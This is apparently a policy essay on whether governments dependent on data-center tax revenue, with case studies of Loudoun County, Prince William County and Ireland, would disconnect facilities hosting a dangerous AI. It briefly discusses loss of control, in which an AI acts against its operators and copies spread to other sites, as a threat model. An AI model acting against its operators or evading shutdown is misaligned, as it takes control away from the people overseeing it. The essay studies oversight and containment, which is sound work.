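# Whether host governments would act against economically vital AI facilities

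## The question and the reasons a government might hesitate

Artificial intelligence systems run on specialized chips. Companies keep most of these chips in data centers, which are large buildings or groups of buildings with heavy power supplies, cooling and fast network links. Many of the biggest data centers belong to hyperscalers, which are large cloud computing and AI companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Every data center is in some government's territory, and often a county, a state and a nation all have authority over the same site. These host governments issue the permits, regulate the electricity and collect the taxes. If the AI in a data center became dangerous, they could order the operator to shut it down, but they would have reasons to leave it running if they depended on that data center for revenue, growth or military strength.

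The danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Many accounts of how this could end in catastrophe depend on the number of AI copies. A developer that has trained a model can run many copies at once, and millions of copies, each as capable as a skilled person, might rival a country's workforce. That many copies would need an enormous amount of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI, and therefore data centers. Data centers need land, permits and power lines, and states have legal power over all three, so states could stop dangerous AI. Elon Musk made a version of this argument on Fox News in 2023, The Daily Wire reported. He said the most powerful AI would sit in a limited number of places, hot enough to find from space, and that it might be wise for governments to have a plan for cutting the power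 there.

Parts of the argument are open to dispute. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Shutting down large data centers would therefore shrink an AI population without necessarily ending it. The legal premise also needs qualifying, because according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), states still matter but private firms make many of the most important decisions, including what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Even a government with all the legal powers it needs may therefore learn of a danger late, from the company that created it.

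Even if every premise held, though, the conclusion would only be that states could act. The reassurance depends on their choosing to.

### The ladder of measures

Switching off a data center is the most drastic of several measures a government can take. The table lists them from mildest to most severe.

| Step | Effect on operating facilities | Who usually holds the power |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new building | None; they keep running | Local planning authorities; grid operators and energy regulators for power connections |
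| Impose conditions or fines | They keep running, under new limits or at higher cost | Local and state permitting bodies; state or national regulators |
| Suspend one AI service | The building stays on while one model or product goes offline | National governments, through regulators or export controls |
| Disconnect | The facility stops | National governments, under emergency or security law; sometimes state or local authorities, through permits and safety codes |

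A moratorium, a temporary halt to new data centers or new grid connections, is the mildest of these measures because existing facilities keep running as before. Export controls, which are rules on the goods, software or services that foreigners may receive, can cut off some users from a service while others keep it. Disconnecting a facility means stopping it while it is operating, by cutting its power, network links or permission to run. Some American building codes already give local officials a narrow form of this power. Officials can cut off utilities when a building poses an immediate danger to life or property, though the drafters had fires and faulty wiring in mind.

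The division of powers varies by country. In the United States, counties and cities control zoning, states regulate most utilities, and the federal government holds the national-security powers. In a small unitary country, the central government may hold all of these powers. The split matters because the level of government that depends most on a facility's taxes may not be the one that would have to judge whether its AI threatens the country.

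### Four reasons for reluctance

Tax revenue is the most direct reason for a government to leave a facility running. A building full of expensive equipment can bring in substantial property, sales or corporate tax, and a government that has budgeted for that money would have to replace it or cut services. Jobs matter too, but less than they would at a factory of similar cost, because a finished data center employs few people. Most of the jobs are in construction and in businesses that use the computing.

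The growth that officials hope for is harder to estimate. They may value a data center mainly for the industry they expect to gather around it, and they worry about gaining a reputation for hostility to the technology. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes a dilemma in which too little regulation may expose citizens to risk and too much may limit innovation or drive it elsewhere. An alternative site for computing can be readily available. Through workload migration, the movement of computing work or the machines themselves to another place, a host government could lose its facility while the same dangerous system keeps running elsewhere.

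Rivalry between states mostly influences national governments. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that states have an incentive to remove barriers that might reduce their national power, and finds official policies in both the United States and China that put AI innovation ahead of governance. A government that thinks this way will see disconnecting a data center as helping its competitors.

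### The older theory: business dependence

In 1977 Charles Lindblom, a founder of the pluralist school of political science, and Fred Block, a Marxist sociologist, gave similar accounts of why elected governments are reluctant to harm business investment.

Lindblom argued that voters hold governments responsible for jobs, prices and growth, but private firms make most of the decisions that produce them. A government cannot command a firm to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Hans Blokland's essay *Politics is no Match for Business* quotes Lindblom's conclusion that an official who understands this will favor business and "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so". In a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison", Lindblom added that the penalty for unwelcome reform is automatic. The philosopher Colin Farrelly explains in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007) that many reforms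 trigger unemployment or a sluggish economy, so parties drop ideas that some of their voters would like.

Block explained the mechanism in more detail in *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, an essay that the magazine Jacobin republished in 2020. The people who manage a state, whatever their ideology, need a reasonable level of economic activity, because their taxes and borrowing depend on it and because they lose public support when unemployment rises. Investors largely set that level. Each investor judges the political climate along with wages and markets, and Block calls the sum of these judgments business confidence. When confidence falls, investment falls with it and the government is in trouble, so investors hold a veto that they can use without plotting against the government or even knowing that they are using it.

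Under this theory, a government that shuts down a data center could lose future investment, which a tally of lost tax revenue would not include. The operator has already lost the facility and cannot punish the government by withdrawing the same investment again. But other companies that had planned to build nearby could decide not to, fearing for their own sites. A narrow order with published reasons might deter them less than a vague one.

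Blokland's own example suggests that the veto has limits, because a government eager for the investment still delayed it for months. Tesla built a car factory in Brandenburg, a German state of about 2.5 million people, and promised 12,000 jobs initially. Ministers courted Musk in person, and construction went ahead on provisional permits while environmental reviews and objections were still pending. Production was due to start in July 2021 but had to wait for final approval, and the factory opened only in March 2022.

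Block also argued that the veto fails during major wars, deep depressions and postwar reconstruction. In wartime the state controls flows of capital, military production replaces private investment, and a firm that disrupted the economy would look unpatriotic. In a depression investment is already so low that threatening to withhold it has little effect. If officials came to treat an AI emergency as they treat a war, they might act against a hyperscaler in ways they would never consider in an ordinary year. Block expected investors to regain their veto as the economy recovered, so a facility shut down in such an emergency might not stay off for long.

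Later researchers have questioned how strong the dependence is. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), Przeworski and Wallerstein examined the theory with a formal model and concluded that it is false in a static sense. Once a government has the right taxes and transfers in place, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment. Statistical evidence gives Lindblom and Block more support. In *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, Swank studied 16 affluent democracies from 1965 to 1984 and found that low business investment was associated with cuts in corporate tax burdens, and that the cuts were larger during economic crises. The larger cuts do not fit well with Block's claim that depressions give governments more freedom to act, although no crisis in those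 two decades was as severe as that of the 1930s. Both studies concern taxes, which a government can adjust in small steps, and neither measures how investors would react to a sudden order to stop a running facility.

### The same worry applied to AI

Recent writers on AI have given the theory a harsher form, in which the state comes to depend on AI companies more than on its own citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve human interests largely because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fill armies. If AI systems did most of the work, they would also generate most of the tax revenue, and the state would have less reason to look after its citizens and more reason to look after the AI systems and their profits. They compare this to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can ignore much of their population.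 Competition between countries would push governments further toward relying on AI, since a state that kept humans in charge of defense or economic planning might fall behind one that did not. Companies could also use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion in ways that made them wealthier.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of human influence, and applying their account to a decision about one data center requires a short inference. In the world they describe, disconnecting a major facility would cut off the state's income and perhaps some of its own administration. The citizens who might demand a disconnection would also have lost much of their leverage, so officials would feel less obliged to consider the harm of leaving the facility running.

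Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion from the economics of natural resources. By their test, the curse has taken hold when taxes on AI companies supply as large a share of government revenue as oil does in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). Most governments are still far from that point, since corporate taxes as a whole made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Norway is also their main counterexample, because it had a stable democracy and a capable bureaucracy before it found oil, and its people have done well from the money. A host government with strong institutions might likewise tax AI heavily and remain able to turn it off.

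A critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Disconnecting a major facility would be such an interruption, so these accounts cannot by themselves settle whether a government would do it. They do explain why it might become less likely over time.

Barnett describes five political pathways by which restraint could become infeasible. Two are mainly domestic. Society may come to depend on AI and the public may support its continued development, so the most visible harms of restraint would grow as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life. AI companies may also gain enough influence to block restrictions, through lobbying and perhaps AI-generated persuasion. The other three are international. States may refuse to let rivals verify what they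 are doing, they may fail to deter violations, and geopolitical change, including a war between the United States and China, may make agreement harder. Barnett rates dependence and geopolitical change as difficult to reverse and the other three as reversible, which implies that a government could wait out a lobbying campaign more easily than it could end an economy's dependence on AI.

These pathways concern a milder policy than disconnection. Barnett has in mind an international ban on very large training runs that would let existing models keep serving their users, and he favors that design partly because it limits the costs. In the paper, powering off the chips is a last resort that would eliminate the economic benefits of running AI. Governments should therefore be more reluctant to disconnect existing models than to restrict the training of new ones.

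### A decision rule

A simple rule makes it easier to see how these considerations trade off. A government that weighs costs against benefits will act when

p × s × H > C + R

where p is the probability of catastrophe if the government does nothing, s is the share of the harm that acting would prevent, and H is the harm that the government counts. On the other side, C is the domestic cost, including lost taxes and lost future investment, and R is the loss to rivals. R is the main part of the first-mover cost, the price a government pays for acting before other governments do. Rearranging the rule gives the evidence threshold, which is how probable the danger must look before acting is worth the cost:

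p > (C + R) / (s × H)

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that disconnecting a group of facilities would cost the host country $50 billion, that rivals would gain nothing, that the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm and that acting would prevent half of it. The threshold is then $50 billion divided by $5 trillion, or 1%. If copies of the system were already running elsewhere, so that acting prevented only a tenth of the harm, the threshold would rise to 5%. If acting would prevent half the harm but the government counted only 2% of that harm, as a country with 2% of the world's people might do if it ignored everyone else, the threshold would be 50%. With the original figures, losing a further $450 billion to competitors would raise the threshold from 1% to 10%.

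Each lower step on the ladder has its own threshold. Suppose that suspending a single AI service would cost $1 billion and prevent a tenth of the harm. A government should do that once p passes 0.1%. Also disconnecting the facilities would cost another $49 billion and prevent another 40% of the harm, which is worthwhile only if p is above about 1.2%. Between those two figures, a government that follows the rule will suspend the service but leave the facilities running, and it may look timid to people who think p is higher.

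Real governments depart from the rule in ways that mostly favor delay. Elections encourage delay because voters feel the economic losses from disconnection immediately but never see the disaster it prevents. Those losses also fall heavily on a few parties, such as the operator, its contractors and the county treasury, who know which officials to contact, while the safety benefits are spread over everyone. Officials also risk being blamed for a false alarm. If a government disconnects a facility and nothing terrible follows, nobody can easily show whether the order prevented a catastrophe or there was never any danger, and the officials who signed it will have to justify the cost.

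The rule also treats the decision as if it came up only once, with p and s fixed. In practice p changes as evidence comes in, and s may fall as copies of a model spread to other sites and countries. Waiting for more evidence can seem prudent, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) includes a plan for a world in which leaders take no substantial steps until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm. But Barnett warns that there are no clear points of no return to signal when it is too late. In the illustrative case, a government that waited while p rose from 1% to 4% and s fell from 0.5 to 0.1 would have a weaker case for acting, because its threshold would by then be 5%.

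## Loudoun County, Virginia: tax revenue and zoning

Few governments depend on data centers as heavily as Loudoun County, a Virginia suburb of Washington, D.C. The county has more than 250 of them, and they supply close to 40% of its tax revenue. In November 2026 its nine-member Board of Supervisors voted to suspend new data center applications for a year, but took no action against the data centers already running. If revenue makes officials unwilling to act against data centers, Loudoun's board ought to have been among the most unwilling anywhere.

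### How the county earns the money

Loudoun taxes a data center in two ways. The real property tax applies to the land and building at the rate homeowners pay, 80.5 cents per $100 of assessed value. The personal property tax applies to business equipment, including the data center's computers, which are taxed at $4.15 per $100, about five times the rate on the building.

The computers lose taxable value every year. Suppose a company puts $100 million of servers into a building worth $100 million, and the county assesses the servers at half their cost in the first year and a tenth of it by the fifth (illustrative shares). The company would owe $805,000 a year in tax on the building for as long as the building held its value. It would owe about $2.1 million on the servers in the first year and $415,000 in the fifth. To maintain its revenue, the county therefore needs companies to keep buying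 computers, either to fill new buildings or to replace old equipment. It has had to keep approving new data centers for this reason, according to Marketplace's *What happens if "Data Center Alley" slows down?* (2026).

Most of the revenue seems to come from the computers. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) puts the revenue that Loudoun expects from data centers this year at $1.3 billion. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* puts the value of the county's data center real estate at $41 billion, which would yield about $330 million a year at the current tax rate, or about a quarter of the total.

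Data centers produce this money with few permanent staff. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers once it is running. Virginia Business reported that Loudoun had about 46 million square feet of data centers built or permitted by February 2025. At the auditors' ratio, those buildings would have about 9,200 workers, and the county would collect roughly $140,000 a year in tax per worker.

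Loudoun has spent the money on things voters notice. Over 13 years it built 32 schools and cut the real estate tax rate by 48 cents per $100, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. When County Administrator Tim Hemstreet proposed the budget for fiscal 2026, which began in July 2025, data centers were generating 38% of general fund revenue, which pays for most county services. He proposed cutting the real estate rate by another six cents, which would lower the average homeowner's annual bill from $6,337 to $6,280 despite higher property values. For fiscal 2027, the supervisors kept the rate at 80.5 cents and cut the tax on vehicles, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. They still expected the average homeowner's bill to rise by about $141 because homes were worth more.

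### What losing it would cost

In the fiscal 2026 budget, one cent on the real property tax rate was worth $17.3 million. To replace $1.3 billion, the county would have to raise the rate by about 75 cents, from 80.5 cents to about $1.56, which would nearly double the average homeowner's bill.

That estimate could be too high or too low. The tax base grew by 12% in 2026, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget*, a civic group's slides. Each cent on the tax rate therefore now raises more, and an increase of 67 cents might be enough. But the tax base includes the data centers' buildings, which are worth $41 billion. If that value also disappeared, each cent would raise only about $13.2 million, and the rate would have to go up by about 98 cents.

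Losing a single facility would be a much smaller problem, because $1.3 billion divided among 250 data centers averages $5.2 million each. The table compares the losses, using the 2025 bill and the fiscal 2026 value of a cent.

| What the county loses | Rise in the rate per $100 | New rate | Average homeowner's annual bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average data center | 0.3 cents | $0.808 | about $6,300 |
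| All data center revenue | 75 cents | $1.56 | about $12,100 |
| All data center revenue and the value of the buildings | 98 cents | $1.79 | about $14,000 |

A large AI facility full of new chips would pay far more than the average. If the county lost one that paid 20 times as much, or $104 million a year, and replaced all of the money through the real estate tax, the average homeowner's bill would rise by only about $470. The county would have some time to adjust, because both taxes apply to property whether or not it is in use. The owner of a disconnected building full of servers would still owe tax on them until it moved them out or their assessed value fell.

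The lost revenue from a single site is therefore a weak reason for Loudoun not to act against it. The greater financial risk is the loss of business confidence that Block described, because other companies might stop replacing their equipment in Loudoun. That equipment loses most of its taxable value within a few years, so the county could lose a large part of its revenue even if no other data center closed.

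County officials already worry that data center revenue could decline. In 2023 the supervisors created a Revenue Stabilization Fund with a target of 10% of annual data center revenue. The contribution proposed for fiscal 2026 would bring the fund to about $128 million, enough to replace the revenue from two dozen average data centers for a year, but from the whole industry for only about five weeks.

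The county's dependence on data center taxes has kept growing despite the fund. According to the Loudoun Coalition's slides, data centers account for 45% of local taxes in fiscal 2027 and 69% of the increase in tax revenue. The 45% is a share of local taxes only and leaves out the general fund's other income. The slides describe a strategy of slowing spending growth and using "excess" data center taxes to pay for construction that the county would otherwise borrow for. The supervisors backed the budget unanimously, and the coalition says this was partly because they recognized that the building boom will end.

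Some residents say they would accept higher property taxes to stop data centers. Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired science teacher, told Marketplace that she would pay as much as $1,500 more a year. If the average homeowner's bill rose by that much, the tax rate would go up by about 19 cents, enough to replace roughly a quarter of the revenue from data centers. But she is one person at a county open house, and few homeowners have had to choose between data centers and a bill twice as high.

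### From automatic approval to a pause

For years, companies could build many data centers in Loudoun without a vote by the supervisors if their plans met the written zoning rules, a process called by-right development. Many of the sites were in office and research parks near houses. Opposition grew in 2023, according to D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom*, when the electric utility Dominion Energy announced that it would need four new overhead transmission lines. On March 18, 2025, the board voted 7–2 to end by-right approval. Each application now needs a public hearing and a vote by the supervisors, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

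The board exempted companies that had applied by February 12, 2025, for sites more than 500 feet from homes. They could continue under the old rules if they pursued their applications diligently and made no substantial changes. Four supervisors opposed the exemption, including Vice Chair Mike Turner, who counted 24 applications that qualified.

As of September 2026, companies had not yet built 23 of the exempted projects. According to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*, supervisors Juli Briskman and Laura TeKrony wanted to require hearings and a board vote for these too, and the proposed resolution would also set an expiration date for the existing plans. On September 1 the board postponed the decision to October 6 and asked the county attorney for a legal opinion. FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects* reports that members wanted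 to avoid lawsuits.

The postponement shows that legal risk made the supervisors hesitate even before the projects existed, when the sites had no servers to tax and no users who would lose service. The owner of an operating data center, with equipment installed and customers under contract, would have a stronger claim and could seek far larger damages.

A wider pause had been under discussion since July 22, when the board voted 6–1 to have staff study one. Briskman, who proposed it, said residents had "basically been begging us to do something", according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026) reports that County Attorney Leo Rogers told the supervisors Virginia law forbids moratoria except in narrow circumstances, such as the water crisis during which Virginia Beach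 once delayed building permits. He also warned that a pause probably could not apply to projects that county staff approve without a board vote.

Some of the pressure eased in October, when Amazon dropped its plan for data centers on a former university campus in Ashburn. Residents and elected officials had been fighting the project, according to *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus* (Alnwick, 2026).

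On November 17 the supervisors approved the pause by seven votes to one, with one abstention. EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación de nuevos* (2026), which links to the county's notice, says the pause lasts 12 months. *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026), reporting on the night of the vote, says 10 months. The pause covers new "legislative applications" (those the board itself decides) for data centers and electrical substations. The board can make exceptions for projects that keep the grid reliable. This wording stays within the limits Rogers described and appears to leave the exempted projects free to proceed. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that the pause could harm jobs and investment and lead to lawsuits.

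In the short run the supervisors gave up little money. Existing data centers will keep paying taxes, companies can still build what the county has already approved, and the county expects to finish rewriting its zoning standards in spring 2027. The county would lose revenue later, as installed servers aged and fewer new buildings opened to replace that revenue. Still, a board that gets most of its new tax revenue from one industry chose to slow that industry down, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Lindblom and Block. The supervisors had an unusually clear signal from voters, who could hear the generators and see the power lines, whereas residents might not notice a dangerous AI system until it was too late to act.

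### Prince William County's rejection

Neighboring Prince William County has gone further in refusing new projects. WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* reports that the county's supervisors voted 8–0 against the Dulles South Innovation Center on July 7, 2026. Developers wanted to turn nearly 2,000 acres, mostly farmland and forest, into a campus with 43 million square feet of data centers, almost as much as Loudoun had built or permitted in total by early 2025.

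Less than a week earlier, the developers of another complex in the county, the 1,760-acre Digital Gateway, had given up their legal battle to build it. Wittenberg (2026) cautioned in *Two stunning defeats shake Virginia’s data center capital* that the defeats might not be a turning point. But in September, the board voted unanimously to end automatic data center approvals (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

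Prince William depends heavily on data centers, though less than Loudoun does. Its fiscal 2027 budget proposal projected $549.7 million from them, about 28% of general fund tax revenue, according to Potomac Local (2026). In April, three months before rejecting the campus, the supervisors raised the tax rate on computer equipment from $4.15 to $4.50 per $100 and cut the real estate rate from 90.6 cents to 86.5 cents. The average residential bill fell by $56, according to Prince William County's *Board of County Supervisors Adopts FY2027 Budget*.

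Refusing new data centers while taxing existing ones more makes political sense for a county. Residents avoid having another data center nearby, and the companies already there help pay for a tax cut. But the higher rate makes the county more reliant on its existing facilities, so a board that limits growth may become less willing to lose one.

### The state's part

Virginia exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment. At Northern Virginia's 6% rate, this saves a company $6 million on $100 million of servers. Sowers reports that opponents think the exemptions cost much more than the property taxes from data centers bring in. Even if they are right, Loudoun comes out ahead, because the state bears most of the cost of the exemption and the county keeps the property tax.

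The split caused a long dispute over the state budget in 2026. Senator Creigh Deeds argued that localities that want data centers should pay for the incentives themselves. In Loudoun, the County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* backed ending the exemption, in line with the state Senate's version of the budget.

The General Assembly and Governor Abigail Spanberger eventually agreed on a budget that taxes data centers 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. A facility that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so it would owe about $9.6 million. Unlike the county's property tax revenue, this revenue would end as soon as the facility stopped operating. The tax therefore gives the state a direct financial reason to keep data centers running, especially those that use the most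 power, which often train or run AI.

Business groups objected to the new tax. In *Virginia Should Not Balance Its Budget on One Industry*, Tony Howard, head of the Loudoun Chamber of Commerce, argues that it sends a troubling message to data center companies and other employers thinking of investing in Virginia. This is almost exactly the business-confidence argument Block described, and the state imposed the tax anyway. However, a tax of about a cent per kilowatt-hour is much milder than a shutdown order, and companies can plan for it.

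### Power over a data center that is already running

A Virginia county has little authority to close an operating data center. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which local governments have only the powers the state grants them. The state's zoning law generally lets an existing lawful use continue after the rules change, unless the owner abandons it for more than two years. The votes in Loudoun and Prince William therefore affect future construction but not current operations.

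Counties can regulate some effects of a running facility, such as noise. In October 2025, Prince William County's supervisors sped up a vote on noise rules for data centers, according to WTOP's *Prince William County supervisors expedite vote on data center noise rules* (2025). A county can also go to court to end a public nuisance, and it may act directly if the threat is imminent. Applying these powers, or the building codes that allow emergency utility cutoffs, to the behavior of software would be new, particularly if most of the people in danger lived elsewhere.

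No supervisor in either county appears to have proposed closing a running data center. Loudoun's most serious dispute over an operating site ended with the board making it easier for the site to stay open. Vantage Data Centers runs a facility on Glenn Drive in Sterling on natural gas turbines day and night, because Dominion had told the company that grid power would not be available until 2040. Neighbors complained for months about a high-pitched noise and the turbines' emissions. Dominion then agreed to supply the site in about two years, after which Vantage would dismantle the turbines. On November 5, 2026, the supervisors voted six to three to approve a substation that Dominion wanted, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026).

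The three opponents, including Briskman and TeKrony, objected to tying the substation to relief for the neighbors. The agreement may leave those neighbors living with the turbines until about 2028. The board accepted a slow remedy that kept the data center operating, which was reasonable for a noise problem but would be far too slow for a loss of control.

The case also showed how little of the power supply the county controls. The board could approve or refuse the substation, but the transmission lines needed permission from the State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities in Virginia. As long as Vantage generates its own electricity, even ordering Dominion to cut power would not shut the site down. If Loudoun's supervisors believed that an AI system in the county was dangerous, they could declare it a nuisance and try to act alone, but the operator would almost certainly challenge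 them in court. The supervisors would then need evidence about the system, which the operator or the federal government is much more likely to have.

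## Ireland: a national economy that relies on technology companies

In Ireland the national government holds most of the powers that Virginia divides among counties, the state and Washington. It taxes company profits, controls EirGrid and ESB Networks, which run the electricity grid, and appoints the members of the commission that regulates them. It also relies to an unusual degree on taxes from a few foreign technology companies. Since 2021 the commission has sharply restricted new data centers because it feared blackouts, yet data centers' electricity use has nearly doubled.

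### Almost a quarter of the electricity

Data centers used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 21% in 2023, according to the national statistics office, the CSO. Their share reached 23% in 2025, more than the 18% that all urban households used. All other consumption grew by about 8% over the decade, so data centers account for roughly three quarters of the country's growth in demand. Ireland now has 121 data centers, according to The Irish Times' *Power-hungry data centres fuel increasingly fractious debate about squeezed national grid* (2026). About 97% of the country's data centers are in Dublin, according to the law firm Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026).

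This gives the government a reason unrelated to AI to limit data centers. Switching one off would free power for other customers, although the grid operators would want to do it gradually, because suddenly losing a very large customer can destabilize the network.

### Taxes from three companies

Ireland's reliance on corporation tax gives its government a reason not to act against large technology companies. Companies paid €32.9 billion in corporation tax in 2025, almost a third of all Irish tax, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026), an annual analysis by Revenue, the Irish tax authority. Foreign-owned multinationals paid 87% of that corporation tax. These figures exclude a one-off payment from Apple.

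The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, an independent budget watchdog, has warned for years that too much of Ireland's corporation tax comes from too few companies. Brian Cronin, an economist at the council, estimates in *Corporation tax* (2026) that the three corporate groups that paid the most contributed 46% of it in 2024, or about €13 billion, up from 32% for the top three in 2017. His estimates are based on incomplete company accounts, and he admits they are cruder than he would like. The three groups in 2024 were Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly, according to the Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026). Turner (2026), in *Fiscal warning*, reports a share of 43% for 2025.

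Apple and Microsoft together paid almost €11 billion in tax in 2024, about 9.5% of Ireland's revenue from tax and social insurance. In the average rich country, all companies combined contribute 11.5%.

*More concentration, more risk* (Cronin, 2026) lists dangers that include a failed product, a change of leadership, tighter regulation of the industry and US policies that lead companies to move. Heavy spending on AI adds to the uncertainty, because nobody knows whether it will produce the profits the companies expect. Even so, the government plans to save only €1 of every €8 it collects in corporation tax between 2026 and 2030. *Ireland’s economy increasingly built on shaky foundations* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the budget would be €11 billion in deficit without the windfall, which is the part of corporation tax that officials think the domestic economy cannot explain.

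### Tax on companies and tax on servers

Very little of this money depends on servers being in Ireland. The country taxes companies' profits and has no equivalent of Loudoun County's annual tax on computers. Companies book profits in Ireland because they have put their European headquarters and much of their intellectual property there. A company that buys servers can deduct their cost from its profits over eight years, which lowers its Irish tax bill during that time.

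The tax a technology company pays in Ireland depends only loosely on whether it builds data centers there. In 2018 Apple dropped a plan for an €850 million data center at Athenry, in County Galway, after three years of planning objections and court challenges, but it has remained one of the country's largest taxpayers.

The tax that does depend on the servers is mostly payroll tax on the people who run them, sales tax on what the sites buy locally, and council rates on the buildings. When the Government of Ireland published its *Large Energy User Action Plan* in January 2026, it was still studying the economic impact of data centers. The payroll tax can be roughly estimated. If each of the 121 data centers had 50 workers, the Virginia auditors' figure for a typical building, they would employ about 6,000 people. Cronin (2026), in *More than corporation tax*, calculates that a large technology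 company's average employee in Ireland could bring in around €80,000 a year in payroll taxes. At that rate, which is probably too high for data center staff, the total would be about €480 million, or €4 million per site. Apple and Microsoft paid more than 20 times that total in corporation tax.

Ministers cite higher job figures. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, said data centers employ around 21,000 people who manage and operate the facilities, RTÉ reported. But the government's plan attributes those 21,000 jobs to companies that operate data centers, so the figure presumably includes many office workers who would keep their jobs if one data center lost power.

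Disconnecting a single data center would therefore cost the state little directly. The larger risk is that its owner would respond by moving profits to another country. Cronin considers payroll and sales taxes the safer part of the multinationals' contribution, because factories and offices are hard to move. Corporation tax is more volatile, and a company can change where it books profits without moving any servers. The government would have to guess whether the owner, or other companies watching, would give up the advantages of an Irish base because of one shutdown. A government that expected this would face a very high C in the decision rule, even for a small site.

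### The €13 billion that Ireland did not want

The Apple tax case is some evidence of how much the government will risk to keep companies confident in Ireland. In August 2016 the European Commission, which polices state subsidies in the European Union, ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, plus interest. The Commission objected to two Irish tax rulings, from 1991 and 2007, that had let Apple assign most of its European profits to "head offices" that had no staff or premises and paid no tax anywhere. One Apple subsidiary's effective tax rate had fallen to 0.005% by 2014. The Irish government challenged the order in court, even though the sum was roughly what Ireland then spent on health in a year.

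Michael Noonan, the finance minister, argued that Ireland had to defend the integrity of its tax system, give businesses certainty and resist the Commission's intrusion into a matter that EU members decide for themselves. The government also denied that Apple had received special treatment. Parliament backed the appeal by 93 votes to 36. Opponents on the left, including Sinn Féin and People Before Profit, wanted the state to take the money and spend it on housing and public services. They thought the government was putting multinationals ahead of its citizens.

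The critics' version, in which ministers protected investor confidence without any prompting from Apple, fits Lindblom's argument. But the appeal is weaker evidence than the €13 billion at stake suggests, because Ireland could show its loyalty to investors for a fraction of that sum and nobody's safety depended on the result. Apple was appealing too, so the courts would have heard the case whatever Ireland did. If Ireland's support raised Apple's chance of winning by 10 percentage points (an illustrative figure), the expected cost to the state was €1.3 billion plus legal fees, or less if other countries would have claimed part of the money.

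Ireland and Apple won in a lower EU court in 2020 and lost in the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in September 2024. The state received €10.9 billion from Apple that year and €1.7 billion in 2025, according to RTÉ. Investors did not leave, and corporation tax from all other sources grew by 17% in 2025, according to Revenue. This may be partly because the order came from outside Ireland and the government had visibly fought it, so companies had little reason to blame the government. A host government might likewise avoid blame for disconnecting a data center if it acted under an international obligation, but might not if it acted on its own judgment.

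### The 2021 restriction and the argument over its name

By 2021 the grid had become the more urgent problem. Silicon Republic's *New directions for grid operators on data centre applications* (2021) reports that in September EirGrid forecast electricity supply challenges over the next nine years, partly because of data centers. Two opposition parties, the Social Democrats and People Before Profit, called for limits. The electricity industry had already argued that summer, in EAI's *CRU21060 CRU consultation on Data Centre measures* (2021), that data centers would be central to industrial policy for generations.

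On November 23, 2021, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, the energy regulator, told the grid operators to judge each data center's application by whether the site was in an area where the grid was already strained, whether it could supply its own power, whether it could vary its demand, and whether it would cut its consumption on request. The operators could offer a new connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. According to Capacity Media, the rules applied only to unsigned connection contracts, so companies with signed contracts could go on building. The law firm William Fry notes that the regulator had rejected a moratorium as inappropriate and contrary to government policy, but that its criteria were strict enough to amount to one. The industry expected no new data centers in Dublin before 2028.

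In 2022 Micheál Martin, then Taoiseach (prime minister), said of data centers that "there can't be a moratorium on them," DatacenterDynamics reported. Speaking during a trip to Asia, he argued that companies see their Irish investments as a package, so refusing every data center could mean turning away a great deal of other technology investment. If companies do think this way, refusing data centers also endangers the profits they book in Ireland and the tax Ireland collects on them.

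The Government of Ireland's *Government Statement on the Role of Data Centres in Ireland's Enterprise Strategy* (2022), published that July, described the regulator's direction as allowing the industry to "continue to connect" on certain conditions. It argued that expensive, long-lived buildings help keep technology companies in the country, but conceded that the grid could not accommodate every project. EirGrid knew of up to 1,000 megawatts of prospective data centers without contracts and thought the network could take 300, preferably in the west or southwest. The average request was for 80 megawatts, so there was room for about four projects, mostly far from where companies wanted to build.

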